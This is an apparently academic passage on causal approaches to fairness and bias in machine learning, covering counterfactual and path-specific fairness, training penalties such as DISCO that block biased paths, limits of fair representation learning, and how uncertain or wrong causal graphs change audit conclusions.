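Plečko and Bareinboim raise three objections to counterfactual fairness. First, it considers only the total effect, so it can miss direct and indirect effects that cancel out. In their example, women do better work than men, which raises their pay, but a manager's unconscious bias lowers it by the same amount. Each woman earns what she would have earned as a man, so her salary is counterfactually fair, yet she earns less than a man who does equally good work.

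Second, they object that the standard ignores spurious effects. Suppose a lender rejects everyone from a district where most residents belong to a minority. If race is associated with where people live but does not influence it, changing an applicant's race in the model leaves the address and the rejection unchanged. Kusner and colleagues address this by treating the causes of a protected attribute, such as the mother's race, as protected too. Plečko and Bareinboim reply that datasets rarely record all of these causes.

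The third objection is that, when there are mediators, even a complete graph and unlimited observational data cannot establish whether the standard holds, because doing so requires knowing the equations. Other equations that fit the clinic's records equally well lower the probability from 3/7 to zero, which reduces the woman's average score as a younger patient from 0.208 to 0.036.

This objection is weaker when the violation is blatant. No younger patient scores above 0.4375, so the woman's score would have fallen under any equations that fit the clinic's graph. An auditor can be certain the model is not counterfactually fair without knowing how far her score would have fallen.

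### Fairness along chosen paths

Counterfactual fairness prohibits the attribute from having an effect along any path. Nabi and Shpitser (2018) and Chiappa (2019) developed path-specific fairness, which prohibits effects only along paths that someone has judged unfair.

This allows finer distinctions than the three-way split. The census analysis puts education and marital status in the same group of mediators, so its indirect effect of $5,126 combines both. An employer might be able to justify paying more for a degree but not paying married women less. Separating the two effects requires a graph that gives each mediator its own node.

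A direct path can be fair. For example, age is a real risk factor for melanoma, so a doctor would want the score to respond to it. The path through the pen mark is suspect because it fails at clinics with different marking habits.

Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, apply this idea to text. Their main example is an analyst who asks a language model to invent job applicants of a given sex and age, complete with education, employment and salary. The analyst wants no direct effect of sex on employment or salary, but accepts effects that pass through education. A path is permitted if it contains education, so

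sex → education → employment → salary

may stay, while sex → employment → salary must go.

Their method first uses survey data to estimate how the attributes depend on one another in the real population. It takes a causal graph from a repository or has a language model propose one, and the user chooses which effects to remove. The software then adjusts the survey data one variable at a time, in causal order, keeping each person's rank among comparable people. For example, someone with an unusually high salary for her circumstances still has one after the adjustment. Finally, it draws an applicant's attributes from the adjusted data and tells the language model to write a story containing them.

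Okanović and colleagues tested this with four language models on three American surveys, covering drug use, health and employment, and on an artificial population with known effects. One of the four, Qwen3.8-27B, also extracted the attributes from all the finished stories. When the researchers removed all three effects, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap included zero in all 20 comparisons. When they allowed paths through education in the artificial population, a larger gap in salary remained, as intended.

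The method also works for predictions that run against the causal order, such as predicting an applicant's sex from age, education and salary. After the method removes all the effects of sex, the prediction depends only on age.

The four language models behaved alike largely because the software chose the attributes and the models only wrote them up. We can therefore learn little from the experiments about bias in the language models themselves, or about the rest of each story. A model could give men and women the same salaries and still describe them in stereotyped ways, and the researchers acknowledge that their method does not rule this out. The method also needs representative data and a credible graph.

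### Who decides which paths are acceptable

A causal graph can show that a gap passes through education or a choice of department, and data can show how much of it does. Whether that is acceptable is a moral and sometimes a legal question. Plečko and Bareinboim relate the possible answers to two doctrines in discrimination law. Disparate treatment prohibits direct effects, and they regard this prohibition as the minimum that fairness requires. Disparate impact covers rules that look neutral but have unequal results, and in its most extreme form it would prohibit every effect. The "business necessity" defence falls between these extremes. It allows an employer to argue that a variable is relevant enough to the job to justify using it despite the gap it produces.

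The Berkeley case shows how people can agree on the graph and still disagree about fairness. Suppose the first of the two hypothetical universities is the real one, so that the entire gap of 14 percentage points runs through the choice of department:

gender → department → admission

The university can argue that it treated men and women identically within each department, and that applicants chose where to apply. Plečko and Bareinboim are sympathetic to this view and suggest that society may be "guilty" of creating the wrong incentives while the university does not discriminate. Ignoring the department would also be impractical, since a university cannot use a free place in history to admit someone to physics.

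A critic can reply that the choice of department was not entirely free. In their model, Plečko and Bareinboim attribute women's lower rate of application to science to "various societal pressures", and a university that takes those applications as given passes on the effects of those pressures. The university also has some control over the second arrow, because how hard a department is to enter depends partly on how many places the university funds. It could narrow the gap by expanding the departments that women prefer, without considering anyone's gender.

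The answer may also depend on the purpose of the analysis. A court deciding whether admissions officers broke the law might exclude the path through departments, while a government trying to bring more women into science would want to measure that path.

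## Blocking a biased path during training

Once someone has judged a path unacceptable, developers can try to train a model that does not use it. This also tests the causal graph, because if the graph is right and the path carries dataset bias, blocking the path should improve predictions on data without that bias.

For example, the skin clinic's model that uses age and pen marks has a mean squared error of 0.0998 at that clinic and 0.167 at the clinic where doctors never draw on the skin. A model that uses only age has an error of 0.15 at both. Closing the path through the marks therefore makes predictions worse at the clinic that supplied the training data and better at the other.

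Developers can easily drop the mark when it is a column in a table. In a photograph it is a pattern of pixels, and they have to train the network to ignore it. They usually add a penalty to the training objective that grows with the dependence between the predictions and the bias variable, so they must decide which kind of dependence to penalise.

### Marginal and conditional independence

The marginal criterion requires the prediction to be independent of the bias variable, Ŷ ⊥ B. The conditional criterion requires this only among cases with the same label, Ŷ ⊥ B | Y. Fairness researchers call the first demographic parity and the second equalised odds.

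In adversarial debiasing, developers train a second network to predict B from the main network's internal representation of the input, and train the main network to do its own task while making the second one fail. Most work on this technique has aimed at the marginal criterion. Reimers and colleagues argue that marginal independence is too strict and propose the conditional criterion, which is also what their dependence test checks.

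Enforcing the marginal criterion can cause many errors. Of every 1,000 lesions at the clinic, doctors mark 220, including 140 melanomas, and leave 780 unmarked, including 60 melanomas. A classifier that recognised every melanoma from the lesion alone would call 64% of the marked lesions and 8% of the unmarked ones malignant. It would violate the marginal criterion, which requires the same percentage in both groups, even though it ignores the marks. Any classifier that met the criterion would make at least 123 errors. It would achieve that minimum by calling 8% of each group malignant, which means missing 123 of the 140 marked melanomas.

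The perfect classifier meets the conditional criterion without that sacrifice, just as the pathologist's diagnoses were independent of the patches given the true condition.

### The proof for linear models

Reimers and colleagues prove this difference for their model of biased data collection, in which a true signal D determines the label and, in the training data only, also influences B. Suppose all the relationships are linear and every variable has an average of zero:

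Y = ζD

B = αD + βB*

Here B* is the part of B unrelated to D, and ζ, α and β are constants. The input X mixes D and B, but some function of X recovers D exactly. The ideal classifier applies that function and then computes the label, so Ŷ = ζD.

The covariance of the prediction and the bias variable is then

Cov(Ŷ, B) = Cov(ζD, αD + βB*) = ζα Var(D)

This is zero only if the signal never varies, α is zero (the dataset is unbiased), or ζ is zero (the label is unrelated to the signal). The ideal classifier therefore violates the marginal criterion on any biased dataset whose signal varies and is related to the label.

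To hold the label fixed, subtract the part of the covariance that Y accounts for:

Cov(Ŷ, B) − Cov(Ŷ, Y) Cov(Y, B) / Var(Y)

= ζα Var(D) − ζ² Var(D) × ζα Var(D) / (ζ² Var(D)) = 0

The ideal classifier therefore satisfies the conditional criterion, with zero covariance standing for independence in this linear setting.

The older penalty tends to make a model less accurate because the marginal covariance contains the factor ζ, so training can reduce the covariance by making the prediction respond less to the signal. As an example, the paper cites an age classifier whose score on an unbiased test set fell from 0.789 to 0.781 after its developers removed information about gender. Reimers and colleagues built three penalties for the conditional criterion and report higher accuracy than with existing methods, on artificial images and on photographs of cats and dogs.

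The argument depends less on linearity than on the assumption that the image reveals the signal completely. A classifier whose output always equals the label meets the conditional criterion, linear or not, because its output cannot vary once the label is fixed. If the image does not reveal the signal completely, even a classifier that ignores B can violate the criterion, as the one that scores melanomas by their thickness does. A penalty would push that classifier away from thickness, a real sign of disease, although it never used the marks.

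### The Standard Anti-Causal Model

Kavak and colleagues derive the conditional criterion from a more general graph, the Standard Anti-Causal Model. Prediction is "anti-causal" when a model infers a cause from its effect, as when it infers a disease from the image that the disease has shaped. The label Y, which here also stands for the true condition, can be connected to the image in three ways:

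- directly, Y → X;
- through mediators M that the model should not rely on, such as a chest drain, Y → M → X;
- through variables C on open non-causal paths, such as a patient's age or a cue that selection has tied to the label.

The image then determines the prediction, X → Ŷ. M and C together make up the bias variables B.

The split that Plečko and Bareinboim apply to a gap between groups works here too, with the label in place of the sensitive attribute. It divides the difference in predictions between two values of the label:

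P(ŷ | y1) − P(ŷ | y0) = Stable + Indirect + Spurious

This difference should be large in a useful classifier, because the classifier should respond differently to ill and healthy patients. The stable part runs directly from the condition to the image, the indirect part runs through M, and the spurious part comes from C.

The conditional criterion removes the indirect and spurious parts. For patients with the same c, the indirect part is

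Σ P(ŷ | y1, m, c) × [P(m | y1, c) − P(m | y0, c)]

where the sum runs over all values of the mediators. If Ŷ is independent of M and C given Y, the first factor equals P(ŷ | y1) for every m and can move outside the sum. The brackets then add up to 1 − 1 = 0. The same step, with C in place of M, eliminates the spurious part, so the entire remaining difference is stable.

The proof assumes that the model receives only the image, that C blocks every non-causal path between Y and X and contains no mediators, and that M and X have no unmeasured common cause. Thickness violates the last assumption at the skin clinic because it influences both the doctors' marks and the lesion's appearance. Developers can apply the method only if they have recorded every bias variable for the training images.

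Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee applies only to averages. The model that swaps its scores for large and small melanomas when a mark is present would incur no penalty, for the same reason that it passes the dependence test.

An objection from earlier work is that a network may need the bias variable to interpret the signal. For instance, it must account for a photograph's brightness to judge how dark a lesion is. Kavak and colleagues answer that they penalise only the final prediction, so the network's internal layers can use brightness as long as the output contains no information about brightness beyond what the label explains.

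### Distance correlation as a penalty

Their method, DISCO, trains a network to minimise

prediction error + λ × dCor(Ŷ, B | Y)

where dCor is the conditional distance correlation and λ sets the weight of the penalty. To calculate dCor, the software compares pairs of training images with similar labels. For each pair it measures how far apart the predictions are and how far apart the bias variables are. If images with very different backgrounds also tend to receive very different predictions, the correlation is high.

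The measure ranges from 0 to 1 and is zero only when Ŷ and B are independent given Y, so unlike an ordinary correlation, it also detects nonlinear dependence. It works for several bias variables at once and for numerical labels as well as classes. The sDISCO version evaluates a whole batch of images in a single calculation that needs much less memory.

A network that gave every image the same score would have a penalty of zero, so a large λ can produce a model that is free of bias but useless for prediction. Developers have to find a value that suppresses the bias and preserves the signal the model needs.

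### Results on unbiased test sets

Kavak and colleagues trained networks on biased data and tested them on data without the bias. Other researchers had made the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto pictures of water or land. In the biased training images, the background matched the bird 90% of the time, so the background acted as an unwanted mediator (bird → background → image).

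FairFace is a collection of face photographs, and the task was to predict each person's labeled sex. Kavak's team gave faces with one pairing of sex and skin tone a 90% chance of entering the training set and all other faces a 10% chance, so selection made sex and skin tone correlated. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two classes. CIRCE is a rival penalty for the conditional criterion.

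| Training | Waterbirds | FairFace |
|---|---|---|
| Biased data, no debiasing | 0.730 | 0.744 |
| Biased data, adversarial debiasing | 0.845 | 0.846 |
| Biased data, CIRCE | 0.894 | 0.822 |
| Biased data, sDISCO | 0.874 | 0.850 |
| Unbiased data, no debiasing | 0.908 | 0.904 |

Training on biased data lowered the ordinary network's performance by 0.178 on Waterbirds and 0.160 on FairFace. Using sDISCO recovered about four fifths of the drop on Waterbirds and about two thirds of the drop on FairFace, as one would expect if the traced paths carried the bias.

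The improvement shows that B was a source of bias, but not which graph explains its link to the label, because the same penalty helped both when the cue was a mediator and when selection had created the association. On FairFace, adversarial debiasing, which does not hold the label fixed, did almost as well as sDISCO, so the results there do not clearly favor the conditional criterion over the marginal one. The experiments also used unbiased validation data to choose settings such as λ, which a hospital may not have.

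Debiasing can also make predictions worse. In another experiment, a small language model had to classify whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Words such as "never" and "nobody" were strongly associated with particular answers. In the group of examples where the model did worst, accuracy was 0.616 without debiasing, 0.516 with CIRCE and 0.356 with adversarial debiasing. HSCIC, a third penalty for the conditional criterion, raised it to 0.716, so CIRCE's failure does not show that the criterion or the graph was wrong, although a developer who had tried only CIRCE could easily have thought so.

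### A simulation with true counterfactuals

Accuracy on a test set does not show which path a model still uses. Kavak and colleagues investigated this with simple drawn shapes that their software could redraw in another position without changing anything else. The network classified each shape as large or small, and the shape's horizontal and vertical positions were the bias variables. For each variable, they measured the average change in the predicted probability when they moved the shape.

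When the penalty included both positions, moving the shape had almost no effect on the predictions. In another run, the researchers hid the vertical position from the penalty. The network was still much less sensitive to both positions than after ordinary training, but each continued to have some effect on the predictions.

The hidden path probably weakened because the two positions were related in the training data, so a penalty on one also discouraged some use of the other. The penalty would not reduce the use of a hidden variable in this way if that variable were unrelated to the recorded one, given the label. Kavak and colleagues conclude that developers cannot remove unknown biases and should block all the known ones. The simulation supports this for one arrangement of variables, but in other cases blocking one shortcut might make a network rely more on another.

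A related simulation shows why low sensitivity to the bias variable is not enough. The networks had to estimate a target quantity that determined a shape's vertical position, while the shape's horizontal position was the bias variable. The table shows how much the estimate changed on average when the researchers moved the shape sideways, and what share of the target's variation the estimate captured when they changed the target. The target had a standard deviation of 0.2.

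| Method | Change when the shape moves sideways | Variation in the target captured |
|---|---|---|
| sDISCO | 0.058 | 0.72 |
| HSCIC | 0.064 | 0.60 |
| CIRCE | 0.064 | 0.59 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.084 | 0.48 |

The three conditional penalties suppressed the bias about equally well, but HSCIC and CIRCE lost more of the signal.

### When removing information cannot help

In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) prove a result that seems to contradict these successes. They study fair representation learning, which removes information about a sensitive attribute A from a network's internal representation R. The standard form of this method requires R to be independent of A in the training data, which is the marginal criterion applied inside the network.

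They define two properties that developers would want. In the formulas, I(·;·) is mutual information, which measures how much information one variable contains about another. The image again consists of features due to the condition (X_D) and features due to the attribute (X_A).

*Effective:* I_train(A; R_ordinary) > I_train(A; R_fair) = 0

*Harmless:* I_test(Y; R_fair) = I_test(Y; X_D, X_A)

Fair learning is effective if it removes information about A that ordinary training would have kept. It is harmless if the fair representation contains everything in the image that helps predict the label in the test data. It cannot be both effective and harmless when the training and test data have the same distribution. The proof takes four steps.

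1. A fair representation cannot use X_A, because X_A carries information about A. It can use only X_D.

2. An ordinary, well-trained network uses X_A only if X_A helps to predict the label once X_D is known, which is the definition of a biased dataset. Fair learning can therefore be effective only if the training data are biased.

3. If X_A helps to predict the label in the test data, a representation without X_A loses useful information. Fair learning can therefore be harmless only if the test data are unbiased.

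4. Data with the same distribution cannot be biased in training and unbiased in testing.

The second step's assumption about ordinary training can fail. A network that has too little data or has not finished training might use sensitive features that carry no information about the label. Removing those features could then help even on unbiased data. Jones and colleagues doubt that this matters much for large networks trained on large datasets.

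They also ran 660 training runs on five sets of medical images, with 11 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. When they trained and tested on the original data, adversarial fair learning either lowered accuracy or left it about the same for both groups in every combination. Accuracy fell most where subgroup separability was low. A plausible reason is that when a network can barely tell the groups apart, the few features that distinguish them are hard to separate from the signs of disease.

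In the remaining runs, they biased the training data and tested on the original data. They took half of the ill patients in one group and either blurred their images, removed them, or labelled them healthy. Fair learning helped the affected group when the images were blurred and separability was high, but helped little with the other two kinds of bias. At low separability, it substantially reduced accuracy for both groups.

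### Why both results can be true

The theorem applies when training and test data share a distribution. Kavak and colleagues removed the association between the label and the bias variable from their test data, so the theorem does not rule out their improvements. Both results appear in the example of the two skin clinics, where ignoring the pen marks makes predictions worse at the first clinic and better at the second.

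The theorem concerns the marginal criterion, but switching to the conditional one does not avoid the problem, because no restricted model can beat the best unrestricted one on data from the same source as the training set. Restricting a model makes sense only if its developers expect the bias to disappear or have decided that the model should not exploit it. Jones and Glocker therefore define the fairest model as the model that would perform best on a dataset with every unfair path removed, even if that dataset is hypothetical.

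The experiments are harder to reconcile than the proofs. Jones and colleagues also tested on data without the added bias, and they found the same trends when they repeated the analysis with a conditional version of fair learning. Several differences might explain why debiasing helped so much less in their experiments than in Waterbirds. A background of water or land is much easier to see than a patient's sex in a photograph of the retina. The link between cue and label in Waterbirds was also very strong, so the ordinary network had more accuracy to regain. One of the three biases that Jones and colleagues added consisted of wrong labels, which the Standard Anti-Causal Model does not cover. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time with the same penalty.

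Using debiasing to check a causal graph also requires test data without the bias, which are hard to find. Jones and colleagues point out that anyone who had an unbiased dataset could train on it instead. A small unbiased dataset may still be enough for the check, since comparing two trained models takes far fewer images than training one.

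## When the causal graph is assumed and may be wrong

Auditors rarely have the unbiased test data that would help them check a causal graph. Most draw the graph from background knowledge or estimate it from the records they want to explain. Those records usually fit several graphs, which can imply opposite remedies.

### Three explanations for one gap

At the skin clinic, 10% of lesions in younger patients and 30% in older patients are melanomas. In the clinic's causal graph, age causes this difference, so moving a patient from the younger group to the older one would raise the probability that her lesion is a melanoma by 20 percentage points.

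Suppose instead that the clinic recruits half its patients at a fishing port and half at an inland university, and that nobody records where each patient was recruited. At the port, five sixths of the patients are older, and 35% of lesions are melanomas at any age because everyone works in strong sun. At the university, one sixth are older, and 5% of lesions are melanomas at any age. Of every 600 older patients, 500 come from the port and 100 from the university, so 175 + 5 = 180 of them, or 30%, have a melanoma. The same calculation for younger patients gives 10%. Age now has no effect on melanoma, and the difference between the age groups comes from the recruitment site, which is a hidden confounder, C.

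Selection could also produce the gap. Suppose 10% of lesions are melanomas at every age and the clinic sees every lesion in younger people. Suppose also that older people always come in for a melanoma but often ignore a benign lesion. Of 300 lesions in older people, the clinic sees all 30 melanomas and only 70 of the 270 benign lesions, so 30% of the lesions it sees are melanomas.

| Explanation | Graph | Effect of age | What developers should do |
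|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing raises the risk | A → Y | 0.2 | Keep age as an input |
| Recruitment site | A ← C → Y | 0 | Record the site and use it instead of age |
| Selection | A → S ← Y | 0 | Collect the missing benign lesions |

If doctors' pen marks depend only on the disease, each combination of age, diagnosis and mark is equally common under all three explanations. More records of the same kind therefore can't show which explanation is right, and choosing the wrong one can harm patients. If the recruitment site explains the gap, a model that scores younger patients 0.1 because of their age would underestimate their risk at the port, which is 0.35. If ageing explains it, a model that leaves out age would miss a real difference in risk.

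### Markov equivalence and "no fair lunch"

Some graphs imply exactly the same independences among the same variables, which makes them Markov equivalent. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Identifiable Structures Helps Avoid Bias in DNN-based Supervised Causal Learning*, give the standard criterion. Two acyclic graphs are Markov equivalent if and only if they match in both of these respects:

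- their skeletons, meaning which pairs of variables an arrow joins, whichever way it points;
- their v-structures, meaning the colliders whose two causes no arrow joins.

The clinic's graph, A → Y → B, is equivalent to A ← Y ← B and to A ← Y → B. All three have the same skeleton and no v-structure, and all imply that age and marks are independent given the disease. The graph A → Y ← B has the same skeleton but a v-structure at Y, so the clinic's records can rule it out. The graph with a hidden recruitment site falls outside this definition because it has an extra variable, but it implies the same independences among the three recorded variables.

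Stronger assumptions can sometimes make an arrow's direction detectable, such as assuming that every effect is linear and that the random influences do not follow a bell curve. Zhang and colleagues note that such assumptions can be hard to verify.

Jones and colleagues conclude that, for any training dataset, someone could construct opposing causal models that fit it equally well, and the same classifier or fairness metric would be appropriate under one model and inappropriate under the other. They call this "no fair lunch", after the "no free lunch" theorems about the limits of learning algorithms. They illustrate it with pairs of medical examples whose causal structures cannot be distinguished using observational data. If unequal access to clinics ties race to skin cancer in a dataset, resampling the data or hiding race from the classifier may help. But if age is a real risk factor for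 Alzheimer's disease, hiding it makes the classifier worse, and developers may even need to supply age as an extra input.

Fairness metrics also depend on causal assumptions. Equal opportunity, which requires a classifier to identify the same share of ill people in each group, is appropriate when every causal path is fair and future patients resemble those in the training data. Demographic parity, which requires the same share of positive predictions in each group, is appropriate when the unfair paths will disappear. Jones and colleagues suggest that conflicting metrics are often based on different assumptions about what an "unbiased dataset" is.

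The argument is about what a dataset can establish by itself. A dermatologist has other reasons to believe that the risk of melanoma rises with age, and the clinic could start recording where it recruits. Jones and colleagues accept that a standard set of remedies may work in fields whose datasets share a causal structure and have obvious sources of bias, but they doubt that medical imaging is such a field.

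### How a graph can be wrong

The conditional dependence test wrongly indicated that a model used pen marks because the graph omitted a confounder, lesion thickness, which affected both the marks and the model's scores. In an analysis of a gap between groups, a missing confounder can make a spurious effect look indirect, or even direct. This mistake can seldom be detected from the data, because a hidden common cause can produce the same dependence as an arrow between two variables.

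*Combining Fairness and Causal Graphs to Advance Both* (Cohausz, Kappenberger and Stuckenschmidt, 2024) describes a case where an error in the graph reverses the remedy. Motivation helps students pass two courses, and the professor of the first course discriminates against one gender. The task is to predict who will pass the second course, where nobody discriminates. If the school has no record of motivation, an algorithm that learns graphs from data will probably produce one in which gender affects the second course's result both directly and through the first course's result.

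The same graph would also describe a school where gender really affects the second result. Developers there should remove gender and reduce its influence through the first result. At the original school, removing only gender would introduce a bias, because the model uses gender to correct the unfair marks from the first course. The developers should keep both gender and the first result, or remove both. Cohausz and colleagues' software checks whether the direct and indirect effects point in opposite directions. This is a clue but not proof, because real effects can also oppose each other.

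**A reversed arrow.** With every arrow in the clinic's graph reversed, marking every lesion appeared to raise the melanoma rate from 20% to 63.6%. *Use What You Know* (2026) describes a neural network that estimates causal effects from data and a partial graph. In a test where the data could not show an arrow's direction, the researchers gave the network the wrong direction, and it returned the effect that would be correct if that graph were true. They advise leaving an uncertain arrow unspecified. Data can reveal a reversed arrow only if the reversal creates or removes a v-structure, or if stronger assumptions hold.

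In two studies, omitting a real arrow from the causal graph affected results more than adding a false one. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) tested a measure of discrimination on a system known to discriminate. The measure was 0.430 with the correct graph and 0.445 with a false arrow added, but it fell to 0.012 when the arrow A → Y was omitted, so the audit missed the discrimination. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) tested a method that divides a prediction among variables along causal paths. Removing or reversing arrows made its results worse, while adding false ones hardly changed them.

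An extra arrow can still make an answer less precise. In a simulation in *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026), the correct graph gave a range of 0.01 to 0.41 for an effect. Adding one false arrow widened the range to between −0.23 and 0.59, and adding two widened it to between −0.35 and 0.67. Both wider ranges contained the range from the correct graph.

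An auditor who is unsure about an arrow should usually include it, unless it changes another variable's role. For example, an arrow from age to the recruitment site would turn the site from a confounder into a mediator, and the analysis would count the site's influence as indirect instead of spurious. The data can reveal a missing arrow if they contradict an independence that the graph implies.

**Unmodelled selection.** If a hospital admits only people with at least one of two conditions, the admission rule can create a link between those conditions in its data. A graph that omits the rule would need an arrow or a confounder to explain the link, and an auditor would wrongly expect the link to hold elsewhere. Auditors usually cannot detect this mistake from one dataset, but they sometimes can by comparing data from several hospitals with different admission rules.

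**No overlap.** Suppose all the clinic's older patients came from the port and all its younger ones from the university. Recording the site would no longer help, because age and site would coincide, and either could account for the whole difference of 0.2. The formulas that split a gap have the same problem when no older and younger patients share values of the confounders and mediators. Counting the combinations that contain no patients reveals the problem, but statistical software may extrapolate to them and return a number anyway.

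### Learning the graph from data

Causal discovery algorithms look for graphs that fit a dataset. The PC algorithm starts with a line between every pair of variables, removes lines where it finds an independence, and then uses v-structures to orient as many of the remaining lines as it can. Greedy equivalence search (GES) adds and removes arrows to improve a score for how well the graph fits. Fast causal inference (FCI) works like PC but allows for hidden common causes and selection.

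Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ acyclic graphs, according to *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026). Even perfect data would usually narrow these only to an equivalence class, a set of graphs that fit the data equally well. Software that doesn't account for this ambiguity can produce graphs that contradict the data. Zhang and colleagues consider a neural network that predicts each arrow separately. If the data fit X → T → Y and X ← T ← Y equally well, even an optimally trained network gives each direction a probability of 0.5. A quarter of the graphs drawn from these probabilities are X → T ← Y, which the data rule out.

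*Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) ran three causal discovery algorithms on the Adult dataset, a standard set of American census records for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. PC found a direct arrow from sex to income and several indirect paths through variables such as marital status and working hours. GES also found a direct arrow from sex to income, but no directed path from race to income. FCI found a fully directed path to income only from marital status, and left the influence of the other three attributes examined (race, sex and age) unresolved.

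The measured effects vary as much as the graphs. On the same dataset, *Fairness-Driven LLM-based Causal Discovery with Active Learning and Dynamic Scoring* (2025) compared methods' estimates of how age, sex and race influence income. GES found 5 indirect paths and a total effect of 0.214, while PC found 32 paths and a total effect of 0.386. A method that queried a language model about each pair of variables found 401 indirect paths and a total effect of 0.389. The paper's own method gave a total effect of only 0.008. An auditor could therefore find almost no influence or a large one depending on the method, and two methods could give similar totals through very different sets of paths.

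*Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) used records of 299 patients with heart failure to compare learned graphs with one the researchers had drawn up with a medical expert. If the directions of the arrows are ignored, four algorithms each recovered between 6 and 10 of the expert graph's 27 connections and added between 1 and 4 others. When the researchers replaced the expert's graph with the one FCI produced, all the mediators between gender and death became confounders except the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat.

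The estimated direct effect of gender on death changed from −6.88% to +3.17%. This reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because neither estimate was distinguishable from zero, and the standard deviation under the expert's graph exceeded 39%. The expert's graph is also an uncertain standard, because it rests on one person's judgement and the medical literature, and it contains cycles, which most discovery algorithms do not allow. The experiment shows that the graphs disagree, but not which one is right.

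Background knowledge helps algorithms learn causal graphs from data. In most fairness problems, the outcome cannot influence earlier variables, and other recorded variables cannot influence sensitive attributes such as age. Cohausz and colleagues built these restrictions into discovery algorithms and found that the learned graphs became more accurate on artificial data, where the true graph was known.

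*D-BIAS* (Ghai and Mueller, 2022) let people correct a graph learned by PC and showed them, after each change, how well the new graph fitted the data. Such scores can expose a badly wrong graph, but they generally cannot help someone choose between Markov-equivalent graphs, because those graphs can fit equally well. The clinic's three explanations would likewise all pass any test of whether age and marks are independent given the disease.

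### Asking how strong a hidden factor would have to be

Sensitivity analysis calculates how large a particular kind of error in the graph would have to be to change the conclusion. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) traces the method to research on smoking and lung cancer.

For the clinic, suppose that the two recruitment sites supply equal numbers of patients and that the effects of site and age simply add up. The part of the gap that the site explains is then

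(difference in the share of older patients) × (difference in melanoma rates at the same age)

For the port and the university, this is 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.2, which is the entire gap. If the sites differed by only 30 percentage points in their share of older patients and 20 points in their melanoma rates, they would account for 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 of the gap, and the remaining 0.14 would be the effect of age.

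An auditor can also calculate how strong a hidden factor must be to explain the whole association between age and melanoma. If age had no effect, the two sites' melanoma rates would have to average 20%, so they could differ by at most 40 points. The shares of older patients would therefore have to differ by at least 50 points. Someone who knows how the clinic recruits can judge whether a gap that large is plausible without knowing the true graph.

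Kilbertus and colleagues applied this approach to counterfactual fairness. In their main example, a model predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades and admission test scores. The assumed graph says that race affects both earlier grades and test scores, and that earlier grades affect test scores. The researchers estimated the part of earlier grades that race did not explain and the part of test scores that neither race nor earlier grades explained, then trained a predictor on these two remainders. If the graph is right, the predictor is counterfactually fair with respect to race.

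They then allowed the two remainders to have a hidden common cause, represented by a correlation p. For each value of p, they refitted the equations, calculated what each student's results would have been as a member of another racial group, and measured the average squared change in the prediction. This change was zero without confounding, rose quickly for small correlations, stayed roughly level between 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. They suspect that the first rise came partly from a slightly wrong model and the second from numerical instability. A second experiment, which predicted the health of staff in Britain's National Health Service from three measures of their satisfaction at work, showed a similar pattern.

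In both experiments, the supposedly fair predictor stayed less unfair than two ordinary predictors, one that used race and one that left it out. The comparison is slightly uneven, because for the ordinary predictors the researchers measured how far the predictions differed from those of the supposedly fair predictor, not how much they would change with a person's race. The results show how gradually the guarantee weakens, but they are less convincing evidence that the fair predictor would always be the better choice.

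Faulty data can undermine much simpler fairness metrics. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) considered three problems: a recorded label that only approximates the outcome of interest, people missing from the data, and policies that influence the outcome, as when a bank's interest rates affect who repays a loan. They examined 14 standard fairness datasets and found at least one of these problems in each, and all three in about 60%.

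Their method represents each data problem in a causal graph, limits how large the problem can be, and searches for the best and worst values of a metric that fit the data. They tried it on a classifier trained to satisfy equalised odds on the Adult dataset. With up to 5% of labels wrong and 5% of people missing, this seemingly fair classifier could have the highest possible value of the unfairness measure, although that worst case need not be likely.

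Demographic parity was the most robust metric, as expected, since it does not use the recorded outcome. It can still be the wrong metric if the groups really differ. Fawkes and colleagues also examined data on COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, and found that removing one arrow from unrecorded characteristics to the faulty label narrowed the possible false negative rates from a range to a single value. They recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible and adding more to see which ones produce the result.

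### Using several graphs at once

If experts cannot agree on a causal graph, developers can try to make predictions fair under several. In *When Worlds Collide*, Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017) relaxed counterfactual fairness so that a prediction may change slightly with the sensitive attribute. Their training penalty keeps that change below a threshold under every candidate causal model.

At the clinic, if the graph in which age causes melanoma were correct, a strictly fair model could not use age or the marks, because age influences the marks through the disease. Under the graph with the recruitment site, the model could use the marks but not age. A model that had to be fair under both graphs could therefore use neither feature, and would give everyone the same score of 0.2. Its mean squared error would be 0.16, compared with 0.106 for a model that used the marks. A looser threshold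 would allow the marks some influence, but no threshold would protect against a graph that nobody had listed.

Valério and colleagues generate candidate causal graphs automatically. They resample the data many times, learn a graph from each sample, and add every graph that is Markov-equivalent to it. For each graph, they calculate how often changing the sensitive attribute would change a classifier's decision, and they report the range across graphs.

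In an experiment with three variables and 100 resamples, the procedure produced 327 graphs. Requiring the sensitive attribute to come first reduced this to 109, and the average variance of one classifier's counterfactual scores fell from 0.0126 to 0.0006. Forbidding an arrow from the attribute to one of the other variables also made the scores very stable, but lowered the measured rate of changed decisions. A narrow range therefore means that the graphs give similar results under the chosen restrictions, which may be wrong. The discovery algorithm also assumes that the data have no hidden common causes or selection bias, so the procedure could miss both of the clinic's alternative explanations.

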